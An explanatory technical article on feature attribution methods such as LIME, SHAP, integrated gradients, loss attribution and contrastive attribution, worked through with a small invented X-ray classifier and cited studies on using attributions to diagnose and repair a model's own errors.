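# Using feature attribution (LIME, SHAP and related methods) to trace and correct a system's own errors

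## What it means for a system to attribute its own errors

Feature attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, explain a particular output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number for its contribution to that output. Developers mostly use these methods to inspect a model by eye, but a system can also apply them to its own mistakes, to work out which inputs or internal parts contributed to a wrong output and then correct itself. Whether that succeeds depends partly on what the numbers measure and partly on matters outside the attribution, such as how the system finds out that it was wrong.

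### Basic terms and an example

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Features are the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. The output is usually a score or a probability. Each training example has a correct answer, called its label, and the loss measures how far the output is from the label. An error is an output that disagrees with the label. A component is a part of the system, such as one layer of a neural network or, in a larger system, a search tool or one agent in a team.

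Suppose a network reads chest X-rays and outputs a probability of pneumonia. For one healthy patient it outputs 0.9, which gives a loss of −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3, under the usual logarithmic loss. Greying out a small metal tag that staff at one hospital place in the corner of the image lowers the probability to 0.3 and the loss to about 0.36. By this simple test, the tag contributed 0.6 to the output.

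Those figures are invented, but real networks have had the same problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so knowing the hospital made the label much easier to guess. They scored the network by the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled images. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and one of its strongest cues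 was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

### The four steps of self-correction

To correct itself, a system would have to detect that an output is wrong, attribute the error, choose a repair, and check that the repair works and harms nothing else. Several groups have described roughly this process. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, divide the upkeep of a deployed model into monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, start from images with unusual attributions, locate the misleading object in them, revise the model and evaluate it again. Researchers working on language models tend to describe the steps as detecting, locating and correcting an error.

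To detect an error, a system needs a label or some substitute for one. Attribution methods explain right and wrong answers alike, and their scores don't show which answers are wrong. The X-ray network looked excellent on held-out images from its own hospitals, and its weakness showed only when it was tested on labelled images from Indiana. Rauba and colleagues point out that, in deployment, true labels often arrive late.

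The available substitutes are all weaker. A statistical alarm can detect when incoming data drift away from earlier data, but harmless changes also set it off. Some automatic checks need little enough computation to run while a language model is still reasoning, as in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), but they cover only claims that a program can verify. A model's own confidence is always available but can be uninformative. In one task in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged how two sentences relate, and the probability it had given its first answer was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with whether it later endorsed that answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found that self-correction works well in tasks that provide reliable external feedback.

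The attribution step needs access to the model, either to run it repeatedly on altered inputs or to read its gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input). It also needs a baseline, which is a stand-in for any feature the method treats as absent. The invented example used a grey patch, and a different baseline could have changed the result.

To choose a repair, a system needs a set of possible repairs and a rule for selecting one based on the diagnosis. Rauba and colleagues describe a sensor fault that scrambles 80% of the labels in one batch of data. Retraining on the newest data, the routine response to falling accuracy, would in this case do more damage than leaving the model alone. In a simulated diabetes task, they changed the relation between the inputs and the disease and also corrupted 5% of the values in two columns. Accuracy was 0.44 without retraining and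 about 0.70 with standard retraining methods. It reached 0.93 with a system in which a language model proposed reasons for the drop and then matching fixes. With eight corrupted columns, that system reached only 0.68, against 0.54 for the best alternative. The experimenters had planted the fault themselves, and the language model worked from summary statistics of the data, not feature attributions. The result therefore supports diagnosing before repairing but does not show whether attributions make good diagnoses.

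The final check requires labels again. It uses cases that played no part in choosing the repair, and should include some the model already handled correctly. Rauba and colleagues apply a fix only if it beats doing nothing on a sample of recent data.

A system can be good at one of these steps and poor at the next. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older language models a set of school mathematics problems and collected their wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 45 when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 and fixed 43. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and GPT-3.5's high score may partly reflect a tendency to reject solutions. Even so, recognising an error and repairing it seem to be separate abilities.

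### Three questions about causes

"What caused this error?" can mean at least three things, and the X-ray case gives each a different answer.

Feature attribution estimates which inputs influenced a particular output, while holding the trained model fixed. For an image with the metal token, a reasonable answer might be the token and other traces of the hospital.

The model came to depend on the token because its training data combined two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. Neither that difference nor its causes are visible in any single image. Zech and colleagues trace the difference partly to the patients, since most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. They also suspect the labels, because their software for reading Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as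 a possibility.

One can also ask what change would prevent the error. Cropping out the token would probably have failed, because the network would have had plenty of other cues. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Changing the mix of training data looks more promising. The same researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. With 5% at each, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. Balancing the data closed the gap but greatly lowered the score on the two training hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

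*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution from component attribution, which scores the parts inside a model, and data attribution, which scores training examples. The classic form of data attribution removes one training example, retrains the model, and subtracts the old loss on a test case from the new one. A negative result means that the example had been making the error worse. Retraining once per example takes too much computation for large models, so most methods approximate the result. Zhang and colleagues stress that all three kinds of attribution rest on the same few techniques, chiefly perturbing something and recording what happens. This similarity makes it easy to use a score from one kind of attribution to answer a question that requires another. Whichever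 kind is used, someone still has to make the proposed change and run the system again to confirm that it prevents the error.

Practitioners' own guesses show how wide the field of possible causes is. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 31 people who build models. Each saw misclassifications by a bird-recognition model and a credit-scoring model, and explained in free text what might have gone wrong and how to fix it. Their hypotheses were:

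- wrong labels in the training data
- unfinished or badly tuned training
- a spurious correlation, that is, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task
- a test case that resembles another class
- classes that overlap in their features
- too little variety in the data
- too few examples of some classes
- too little data altogether

Some developers proposed correcting or deleting bad labels, or repairing the labelling process. Others proposed tuning the training, redesigning the model, giving certain examples more weight, or collecting new data aimed at the weak spot. A few proposed first inspecting feature attributions to find out which features had led to the error. Participants also chose which simulated change to the training data was most useful for understanding an error. Giving some examples more weight received 39% of the choices, removing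 examples 38%, and changing labels 23%.

The survey records what developers suspect, but nobody established which suspicion was right. Of the eight hypotheses, a feature attribution could fairly directly show only one, the spurious correlation. If wrong labels had taught the bird model to confuse two species, the attribution might highlight the beak and wings, just as it would for a correct answer. Some participants also wanted any fix to leave the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged, which the fourth step addresses.

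### From readers to programs

The mathematics behind SHAP dates from the early 1950s, when Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players according to what each adds on average as the group forms. Attribution for modern neural networks began around 2013 with maps of the pixels an image classifier was most sensitive to. LIME followed in 2016, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which treats features as Shapley's players. Over the next few years, researchers built attributions into procedures for repairing image models. Language models, and the agents built from them, made it possible to describe a system's own error to it in words and ask it to try again.

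Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME to explain a model's predictions to people. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects. LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header and appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism group. They showed such explanations to crowd workers with no training in machine learning and asked which words to delete. After three rounds of deletions, each taking under four minutes, the retrained classifiers did better on the websites.

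The workers knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The attribution gave only the word's weight, and a relevant word could have had the same weight. A program that acts on attributions needs another source for this knowledge, perhaps a list of forbidden features, labelled data gathered in another setting, or a language model's general knowledge. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the repair of medical image models, including the search for further images with the same flaw, but still relies on developers and medical experts to confirm that a suspicious pattern, such as a plaster next to a harmless mole, is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

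The "self" in self-correction usually refers to more than the model. Rauba and colleagues define a self-healing system as a deployed model together with a mechanism that monitors and modifies it. A language model can serve as both, which removes the need for a separate mechanism, but the same blind spots may then affect both its answer and its review of that answer.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a system can use attribution to trace and correct its own errors. Proofs establish what an attribution can reveal about every model that meets certain conditions, so they apply to real models only if those models meet the conditions. In experiments with planted faults, researchers know what a good explanation should highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Planted faults tend to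 be simpler than natural ones, however. Studies of natural and deployed failures are more realistic, but usually nobody knows the true cause, and an attribution can look plausible and be wrong. Repair experiments measure whether a change based on an attribution reduces errors on new cases, and what it makes worse elsewhere. Crediting the attribution requires a comparison with the same kind of repair aimed at random or by a simpler rule. Trials with language models and agents also need to be compared with a second attempt made without the attribution, because, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, apparent gains from self-correction often come from sampling another answer.

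## How LIME and SHAP compute an attribution

LIME and SHAP both explain an output by switching features off, running the model again and recording how its score changes. They differ in how much weight they give each altered input and in how they divide an interaction, an effect that two or more features have only together.

A small invented classifier is enough to show both methods at work. It has three yes-or-no inputs: a shadow on the lung, a fever, and the hospital's metal tag in the corner of the X-ray. Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the classifier computes

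score = 0.1 + 0.3·shadow + 0.1·fever + 0.3·tag + 0.2·fever·tag

The classifier labels a patient ill if the score is above 0.5. The last term is an interaction, since it adds 0.2 only for patients who have both a fever and a tag. A healthy patient with a fever, a tag and no shadow scores 0.7, so the classifier wrongly labels that patient ill.

### LIME

The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME is local because it describes how the model behaves near one input, and model-agnostic because it needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues compute it in five steps:

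1. Describe the input as a row of switches, all on. In a text each switch stands for a word, and in an image for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make altered copies of the input by turning off random selections of switches, which deletes those words or greys out those patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²). The user sets the width σ.
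5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the switches. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z an altered copy, z′ its row of switches, π(z) its weight and Ω(g) a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty so that g can use at most K features. Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so they select them with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the final coefficients by least squares.

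The patient in the example has no shadow, so only two features can be switched off, which gives four combinations. LIME can query all four. Suppose a combination's weight halves for each feature switched off.

| Fever | Tag | Classifier's score | Weight | LIME's fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.7 | 1 | 0.678 |
| off | on | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.444 |
| on | off | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.244 |
| off | off | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.011 |

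The best linear fit is 0.011 + 0.233·fever + 0.433·tag, so LIME attributes 0.233 to the fever and 0.433 to the tag. The fit gives the patient a score of 0.678 instead of 0.7 because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce an interaction. The attributions also depend on the weights. If the altered copies had almost no weight relative to the original, the attributions would approach 0.3 and 0.5, the drops in score when only the fever or only the tag is missing. If all four combinations had equal weight, the attributions would be 0.2 and 0.4.

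With more features, LIME has to sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and this took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes. They considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get low weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A program that acts on LIME's top-ranked feature could at least repeat the calculation with fresh samples and check whether the same feature ranks first.

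More samples do not help when the features being turned on and off cannot represent what the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Turning patches of the image on and off cannot reveal the role of the tone, because it is spread over the whole picture.

### The Shapley value

SHAP applies Shapley's rule for dividing joint proceeds to the model's score. The rule starts from a value v(S) for every group S of players, which is what the group would earn on its own. For a model, v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. With N as the set of all d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

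φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the group. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

For the misclassified patient, a feature counts as absent when it is set to 0. Adding the fever first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2, and adding it after the tag raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7, so the fever's average contribution is 0.2. Adding the tag raises the score by 0.3 when it is added first and by 0.5 when it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.4. The two averages sum to 0.6, which is the difference between the patient's score of 0.7 and the baseline score of 0.1.

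Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the score with every feature minus the score with none. For attributions this is additivity to the output, which some papers call completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
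- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline why no other rule satisfies all four properties. Any game can be split in exactly one way into bonuses (or penalties) that each apply only when every member of a particular group is present. The null-player property means that features outside the group get no share of its bonus, symmetry and efficiency require the members to split it equally, and linearity allows each feature's shares to be added up. The example classifier is already in this form for the patient, with 0.1 for the fever, 0.3 for the tag and 0.2 for the pair. Each feature gets its own bonus plus half of the shared one.

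Halving the shared bonus is a convention, although many people find it natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) told 34 crowd workers about a patient whose fever and cough together raised a risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer.

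*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula from slightly different properties. It requires that the attributions add up to the output, that a missing feature gets zero, and that a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases the feature's contribution or leaves it the same. LIME's usual weights can violate the first or last requirement. The uniqueness result holds only for a given v(S), and defining v(S) for a trained model requires a further choice.

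### How SHAP makes the calculation feasible

Most models need a value for every input, so leaving a feature out requires some way of filling the gap. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the patient's values for the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S = x_S ]

Computing SHAP values exactly requires knowing how all the features vary together. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proposes a shortcut that treats the features as independent and fills in the missing ones with values from other examples, regardless of the known features. Most SHAP calculations use some version of this shortcut, so when features are correlated, the result can differ from the original definition.

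The number of groups is a second obstacle. Each feature is either present or absent, so d features form 2^d groups, and the model has to run at least once for each. Twenty features need more than a million runs, and a hundred would need about 10^30. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 ways to avoid this many runs. Some sample the groups and work for any model, while others use the structure of one kind of model.

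KernelSHAP is the best-known sampling method. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and gives a group of k features the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so the linear model has to match both scores exactly. In the example, this fixes the intercept at 0.1 and the sum of the attributions at 0.6. Alone, the fever adds 0.1 and the tag 0.3, which leaves 0.2 over. The two one-feature groups have equal weight, so the regression divides the remainder equally and arrives at 0.2 and 0.4 again.

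In practice, KernelSHAP samples only a few of the groups, so its estimates vary from run to run. Pairing every sampled group with its complement can reduce this variation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this version converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that drew more samples for the features with the most variable contributions did better. KernelSHAP's estimates sum to the correct total however few groups it samples, so a correct total does not show that the individual attributions are accurate.

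TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but works only for decision trees and collections of them. A decision tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed score. Reaching a leaf depends only on the features tested on the way there, so a tree ten levels deep involves at most ten features per leaf, even if the data have hundreds. As TreeSHAP moves down the tree, it tracks the share of groups that would reach each branch, separately for each group size because the Shapley weights depend on size. One pass covers all the groups, and the results for separate trees can be added because Shapley values are linear. For T trees with at most L leaves, depth D and M features, the running time falls from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

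### Integrated gradients

Neural networks offer another shortcut, because they can supply gradients cheaply. The gradient at the input itself can mislead: if a score climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is zero, even though the feature produced the whole rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

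IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These integrated gradients also sum to the output minus the baseline output. Between 20 and 300 steps along the line are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference. For an image of 10,000 pixels, a single Shapley ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network. If the fever and the tag could take values between 0 and 1, integrated gradients would also give them 0.2 and 0.4, but the two methods do not always agree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

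### From the attribution to a correction

For the misclassified patient, all these methods rank the tag above the fever. The score is 0.2 without the tag and 0.4 without the fever, so removing either one corrects the decision. Only the tag is an illegitimate reason for the decision, but the attributions cannot show that, as with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

The numbers are also poor forecasts of what removal would do. Subtracting the fever's Shapley value of 0.2 from the score predicts 0.5, but the real result is 0.4, because the interaction disappears along with the fever. Lundberg and colleagues offer a partial remedy in SHAP interaction values, which report joint effects separately. For this patient they would show 0.1 for the fever alone, 0.3 for the tag alone and 0.2 for the pair. (Attributing the patient's loss instead of the score would produce yet other numbers.)

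Correctly suspecting the tag is not enough to determine how to fix the classifier. Blanking out the tag for every patient would prevent this error, but the highest possible score would then be 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier would never classify anyone as ill until someone retrained it or lowered the threshold.

### Baselines and correlated features

All the figures so far use 0 as the default value for an absent feature. Changing this baseline changes the Shapley values, even for the same patient and classifier.

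| Comparison | Baseline score | Shadow | Fever | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with none of the three features | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A patient with only a fever | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A patient with only a shadow | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A mixed group, marginal removal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A mixed group, conditional removal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The fever gets no attribution if the patient is compared with another feverish patient, because both have it. If the comparison patient has a shadow, the absence of one in the first patient counts as evidence of health.

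Zero can be an arbitrary reference even when it looks neutral. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1, although both versions of the model make the same predictions. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline because a black image contains no objects. But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, and the air-filled parts of the lungs are nearly black on an X-ray.

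Using a set of baselines avoids dependence on one reference input, but the choice of set still affects the attribution. Chen and colleagues note that when the baselines are drawn from older men, the attribution explains why an older man's risk differs from that of other older men.

Once the set is chosen, someone must also decide whether the replacement values should fit the features that remain. Marginal removal ignores the remaining features and draws replacements from the whole set. Conditional removal draws only replacements that are plausible given those features. For the last two rows of the table, suppose that half the patients in the comparison group have both a fever and a tag, half have neither, and nobody has a shadow. Marginal removal then scores combinations that never occur in the group, such as a fever without a tag, and shows that the tag affects the classifier's score more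 than the fever does. Under conditional removal, a patient with either feature is assumed to have the other, so either feature alone raises the expected score from 0.4 to 0.7. Adding the other feature then changes nothing, so the two get equal credit.

Conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still ranked the index as important because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference. Marginal removal, by contrast, breaks the links between features. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) points out that this can produce implausible inputs, and that the model's response to them may be misleading.

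Which version of the Shapley value is appropriate depends on the purpose. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) gives two examples of a model that uses only one of two correlated features. In a court, the model predicts reoffending from a previous conviction and ignores race. The defendant wants to know whether the model uses race, so all the credit should go to the conviction. In a hospital, the model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and ignores obesity. Some credit for obesity is useful in this case, since losing weight might lower the heart rate. That interpretation relies on knowing that obesity affects heart rate, because a correlation alone would produce the same attribution. The paper proposes splitting the conditional value into a part that comes directly from the feature and a part that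 comes through its correlations with other features.

Marginal removal is usually the better starting point for a system tracing its own errors, because it describes what the model does with the values it receives. Chen and colleagues also recommend it for debugging. Conditional removal is more useful for finding stand-ins, such as the other traces of the hospital that remain after someone crops out the tag, but it is harder to compute. Few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over exact matches may include only a handful of cases, and the alternatives require another model of how the features vary together.

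### How the features are defined

Attributions also depend on how the input is divided into features. Suppose the metal tag covers four patches of the image and the classifier responds to the tag only if all four are visible. If each patch is a separate feature, the tag's own 0.3 is split four ways and the interaction of 0.2 is split five ways. Each patch gets 0.115 and the fever gets 0.14. The fever now ranks first, although the patches together still account for most of the score, so a program that always removed the top-ranked feature would remove the fever instead of the tag.

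Similar effects occur with real data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained classifiers on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In one case, they kept the classifier fixed but replaced each person's exact age with the median of their age band, using 12 bands, before computing the attributions. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth most important.

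When Hwang and colleagues trained new classifiers on banded ages, the rank of age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. Part of that movement may reflect a real change in how the classifier uses age, since age bands give it less information. The results with a fixed classifier are therefore better evidence about SHAP itself. In those experiments, they also searched for band edges that would make age look as unimportant as possible. The average rank of age fell sharply, yet for at least 88% of people the attributions still added up to the classifier's original decision. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to almost zero.

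They present this as a way for a company to hide discrimination from an auditor. The same thing could happen by accident in a self-correcting system if its developers had grouped the columns for an unrelated reason.

### Bias from unnatural inputs

Greying out part of an image removes information, but it also creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, which may itself change the model's output. Suppose a grey patch lowers the example classifier's score by 0.05 whatever it covers. The tag's attribution would rise from 0.4 to 0.45, and a patch of empty background would receive 0.05 even though its content doesn't affect the score.

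Researchers call this distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, the network switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, the errors tended towards "healthy". They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on randomly masked ones.

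To reduce the bias, MCal leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a linear correction to its final class scores, so that its predictions on masked inputs agree with its predictions on complete ones. In tests on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. Using a model's built-in support for missing values sometimes increased the bias, as it did for boosted decision trees on two of the tabular datasets.

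Sridhar and colleagues also report better LIME and SHAP explanations on the brain scans, because the top-ranked patches alone came closer to preserving the model's original confidence. The correction itself weakens this evidence, because it trains the model to keep its original answer when parts of the input are missing, even when the whole tumour is masked and "healthy" would be a reasonable answer. The attributions describe the corrected model rather than the original, so a system that used them to trace an error would first have to check that the corrected model makes the same error.

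## Attributing an error instead of an output

LIME and SHAP do not use the true label. If two patients have a fever and a tag but no shadow, and only one is ill, their predictions get identical attributions, although the example classifier is right about one patient and wrong about the other.

To explain an error, a method has to attribute a quantity that depends on the right answer, such as the loss or the gap between the scores of the wrong and right answers. A method can also attribute that quantity to components inside the model instead of to input features, which matters when the fault lies in the model's weights.

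### Loss attribution

Loss attribution applies Shapley's rule to the model's loss on a labelled case. The value v(S) of a group of features S is the loss when only those features are present. With squared error, the loss is (label − score)², where the label is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one.

| Features present | Score | Loss if healthy | Loss if ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
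| Fever only | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Tag only | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Fever and tag | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

For the healthy patient, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.49. The fever adds 0.03 if it is added first and 0.33 if it is added after the tag, so its average contribution is 0.18. The tag adds 0.15 if it is added first and 0.45 if it is added after the fever, for an average of 0.30. For the ill patient with the same inputs, the average contributions are −0.22 for the fever and −0.50 for the tag. The sign shows whether a feature increased the error (positive) or reduced it (negative).

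The ill patient's result also shows that a spurious feature is credited whenever it happens to point the right way. If nine out of ten patients with a fever and a tag were ill, the tag's average loss attribution would be −0.42, and it would look like the classifier's most useful input for them. Such averages are common. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) presents SAGE, which divides a model's performance over a whole dataset among its features and gives results similar to the mean of the case-by-case loss attributions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) interprets such a value as the feature's contribution to the model's overall accuracy. To find a misleading feature, a system should therefore look at the cases the model got wrong, individually or in groups, before averaging over the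 whole dataset.

Loss attributions are not simply rescaled output attributions. For squared error, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, use the identity

loss attribution = attribution of the squared score − 2 · label · attribution of the score

For a healthy patient the label is 0, so the loss is the squared score. Squaring strengthens interactions, because each further increase in the score adds more to the loss than the last. The interaction between the fever and the tag accounts for 0.30 of the 0.48 increase in loss, compared with 0.2 of the 0.6 increase in score. Shapley's rule splits the interaction equally between the two features, so the fever's share grows from 33% of the increase in score to 37.5% of the increase in loss.

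Exact calculation is harder for the same reason. The square of a tree's score involves every pair of leaves, so the computation for one tree and one case grows with L²D², compared with L·D² for TreeSHAP. In a boosted ensemble, where each new tree corrects the error left by the earlier ones, qshap processes the trees one at a time, which avoids pairing leaves from different trees.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) handles other kinds of loss with an approximation. It treats the loss as a final step applied to the trees' output and compares the case with one background example at a time, using 200 examples in its experiments. For each comparison, it multiplies every feature's share of the score by the change in loss divided by the change in score. For the healthy patient that factor is 0.48/0.6, or 0.8, so the fever would get 0.16 and the tag 0.32. The total is still correct, but the split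 differs slightly from the exact values of 0.18 and 0.30. The paper also uses loss attributions to monitor deployed models.

With several background examples, the baseline loss can also mean either the loss at the average score or the average of the individual losses. In the mixed comparison group from the previous section, half the patients score 0.7 and half score 0.1. For a healthy patient, the average score of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16, while averaging the two losses gives 0.25. This leaves 0.33 or 0.24, respectively, to divide among the features, so two programs can attribute different totals for the same error.

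All versions need the true label. SHAP's documentation page *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* says that users must supply labels and that even the baseline loss depends on them, as the table's first row shows. If a system without labels used its own answer instead, it would label the healthy patient "ill". The fever would then get −0.22 and the tag −0.50, so the features that produced the error would appear to have prevented one.

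A positive loss attribution also does not predict what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world. Treating the patient's fever, for instance, could change other inputs too. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal effects for this reason, and note that people rarely state the assumptions needed to infer causal effects from attributions.

### Errors of neglect

Loss attribution works best when some feature pushed the score in the wrong direction, but many errors arise because the model gave too little weight to a feature that supported the correct output.

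An ill patient has a shadow but no fever and no tag. The classifier gives a score of 0.4 and misses the disease. With no features present, the loss would be 0.81. The shadow reduces it to 0.36, so the shadow gets −0.45 and the other features get zero. The remaining loss of 0.36 is not attributed to any feature, because loss attributions add up only to the change from the baseline loss. The fault is that the classifier gives the shadow too little weight, and a weight is not an input feature.

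A different baseline points to a cause of the error, but a misleading one. If the patient is compared with one who has all three features, scores 1.0 and therefore has zero loss, the missing tag accounts for 0.26 of the loss and the missing fever for 0.10. A program that acted on these values would add a tag to the image, which would raise the score to 0.7 and make the answer correct for a reason unrelated to the disease.

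### Contrastive attribution

At every step, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens (words or parts of words). It gives each token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Attributing the logit of the chosen token mixes many reasons for choosing it. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives the most weight to "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing". The word "dog" matters more in explaining why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" matters more in explaining why it chose "barking" instead of "walking".

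For an error, the natural comparison is between the wrong token and the right one. Contrastive attribution divides up the difference between their logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right) = h · (w_wrong − w_right)

Here h is the model's last internal state, a list of numbers, and w is the list of weights that turns this state into a token's logit. A difference of 1 means that the model considers the wrong token about 2.7 times as likely as the right one. Most attribution methods can be applied to Δℓ as they are. The simplest erases each input word in turn:

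contribution of word i = [ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(wrong without i)] − [ℓ(right) − ℓ(right without i)]

A word that raises both tokens' logits by 3 gets a score of zero, which filters out evidence about grammar and general subject that supports both tokens. But a word that should have supported the right token and affected neither also gets zero, so this method can also miss errors that occur because the model ignored a relevant word.

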